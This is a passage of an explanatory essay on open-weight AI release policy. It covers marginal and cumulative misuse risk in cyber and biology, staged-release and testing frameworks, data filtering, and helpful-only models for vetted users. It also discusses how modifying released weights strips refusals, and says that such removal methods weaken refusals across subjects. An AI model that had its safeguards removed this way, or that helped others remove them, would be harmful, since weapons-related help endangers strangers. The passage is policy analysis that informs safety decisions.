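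So defenders are still ahead, but only by months. In April 2026, AISI observed some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the lag stays constant, open-weight models will match them between August and November 2026. These dates are rough, because a large jump may take longer to copy than an ordinary improvement, but they are enough to show that a low estimate from 2024 can't simply be applied to current models.

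The risk is less certain in biology. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which language models gave little more help than the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack, but those studies tested models from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss in 2025 also found that the model added only a little. Amodei expects attackers to have the advantage eventually, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while defences would take years. His forecast could be right, but he sells access to closed models, so it needs evidence from people without that interest.

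The result also depends on what people could use without the release. A strong new model may add a lot compared with a search engine. It adds less compared with a hosted chatbot, since people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence despite their safeguards. It may add almost nothing compared with last month's open-weight model, which again raises Wallace and colleagues' objection that small additions accumulate.

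Suppose four developers finish similar models in January, February, March and April, and nobody else will have one until the following January. If only the first developer withholds its model, the public gets one a month later. If only one of the others does, nothing changes. Each developer can correctly say that its release made little difference, but if all four withheld their models, the delay would be twelve months. Adding up the marginal risk of each release therefore understates the risk of the whole series.

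Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have to coordinate, and that their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers. One remedy for accumulating risk is to compare each new model with those available at a fixed date as well as with its latest rivals. Tse and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release. Defences can accumulate too, so the objection doesn't prove that the total risk is unacceptable.

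### Positions in between

Many people reject both a ban on capable open-weight models and the release of every model regardless of what it can do. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes a ban, but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Tse and colleagues would have the developer test the most dangerous version that others could make from the weights:

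- If even the modified versions pose an acceptable risk, the developer publishes the weights.
- If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages.
- If the model crosses a limit set in advance, such as one for biological threats, the developer suspends the release.

The framework's example of a staged release is GLM-5.3. Its developer, Z.AI, first let vetted security partners examine the model, then widened hosted access, and released the weights last. Z.AI also co-wrote the framework, so this is a company's account of its own good practice. Such tests are also rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found only one whose developer had followed all four practices it checked. Most had followed none.

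The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories legal permission to cooperate against security threats. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once the models had passed independent tests. The think tank admits that few models would be both strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish.

A libertarian can object that tests only move the decision from companies to officials. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the effect of restrictions on innovation and liberty is currently a greater danger than the security risk, and that open models are valuable partly because they protect against government interference with information. Supporters of testing can reply that a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons needn't examine its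 opinions. That reply is convincing only if the list of tested subjects stays short and public.

Developers can instead filter a few dangerous subjects out of the training data and leave style and opinion to the user. This compromise fits the pattern Casper and colleagues described, in which filtering is durable for whole scientific fields but not for habits such as refusing. It makes the model somewhat less useful to legitimate biologists, although they can put the missing documents in the prompt. It also can't prevent deepfakes, because a user can teach an image model a new face with a few photographs. A government could use the same technique to remove history it dislikes, so accepting filtering for pathogens doesn't settle who should choose what to filter.

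The developer could also keep a helpful-only model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, on its own machines and offer it to vetted users. A security team or a virus laboratory would get full answers, and the developer could end access after misuse. But vetting favours people backed by institutions. An unpublished novelist would probably fail it, and the creator of the removal tool would see the division he fears between the powerful and everyone else. Approval would also need to be quick, because a company under attack can't wait a fortnight. Restricting only a few subjects would address most of the novelist's complaint.

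### Different answers for different content

Someone can support user control for one kind of content and oppose it for another without being inconsistent. The table applies the same two considerations throughout: who bears the harm and how much a modified model adds.

| Content | Who mainly bears the harm | What a modified model adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rude or informal tone | the user, who asked for it | very little |
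| Political opinion | the user, but also the public if someone automates propaganda | little for one reader, possibly a lot for a campaign |
| Lawful erotic fiction about invented adults | the user, if anyone | convenience and privacy |
| Sexual images of a real person | the person shown, who didn't agree | a great deal, since no skill is needed |
| Help with weapons | strangers, possibly in large numbers | disputed, and likely to grow with capability |

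Someone who thinks adults should have authority over their own lives but not over other people's would leave the first three uses in the table to the user, with some hesitation about automated propaganda, and refuse the last two. Others can accept every entry in the table and still disagree, for reasons that more data wouldn't settle. Someone who thinks erotic fiction coarsens society will count a harm that the third row leaves out, and someone who distrusts every gatekeeper may accept more risk in the last row.

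This mixed view is hard to put into practice because most removal methods weaken refusals in general, so a model modified for erotic fiction may also answer questions about explosives. Even training meant only to change tone can accidentally weaken other refusals. Someone who wants the first three freedoms without the last two therefore needs a model changed for a stated purpose and tested on the subjects it should still refuse.
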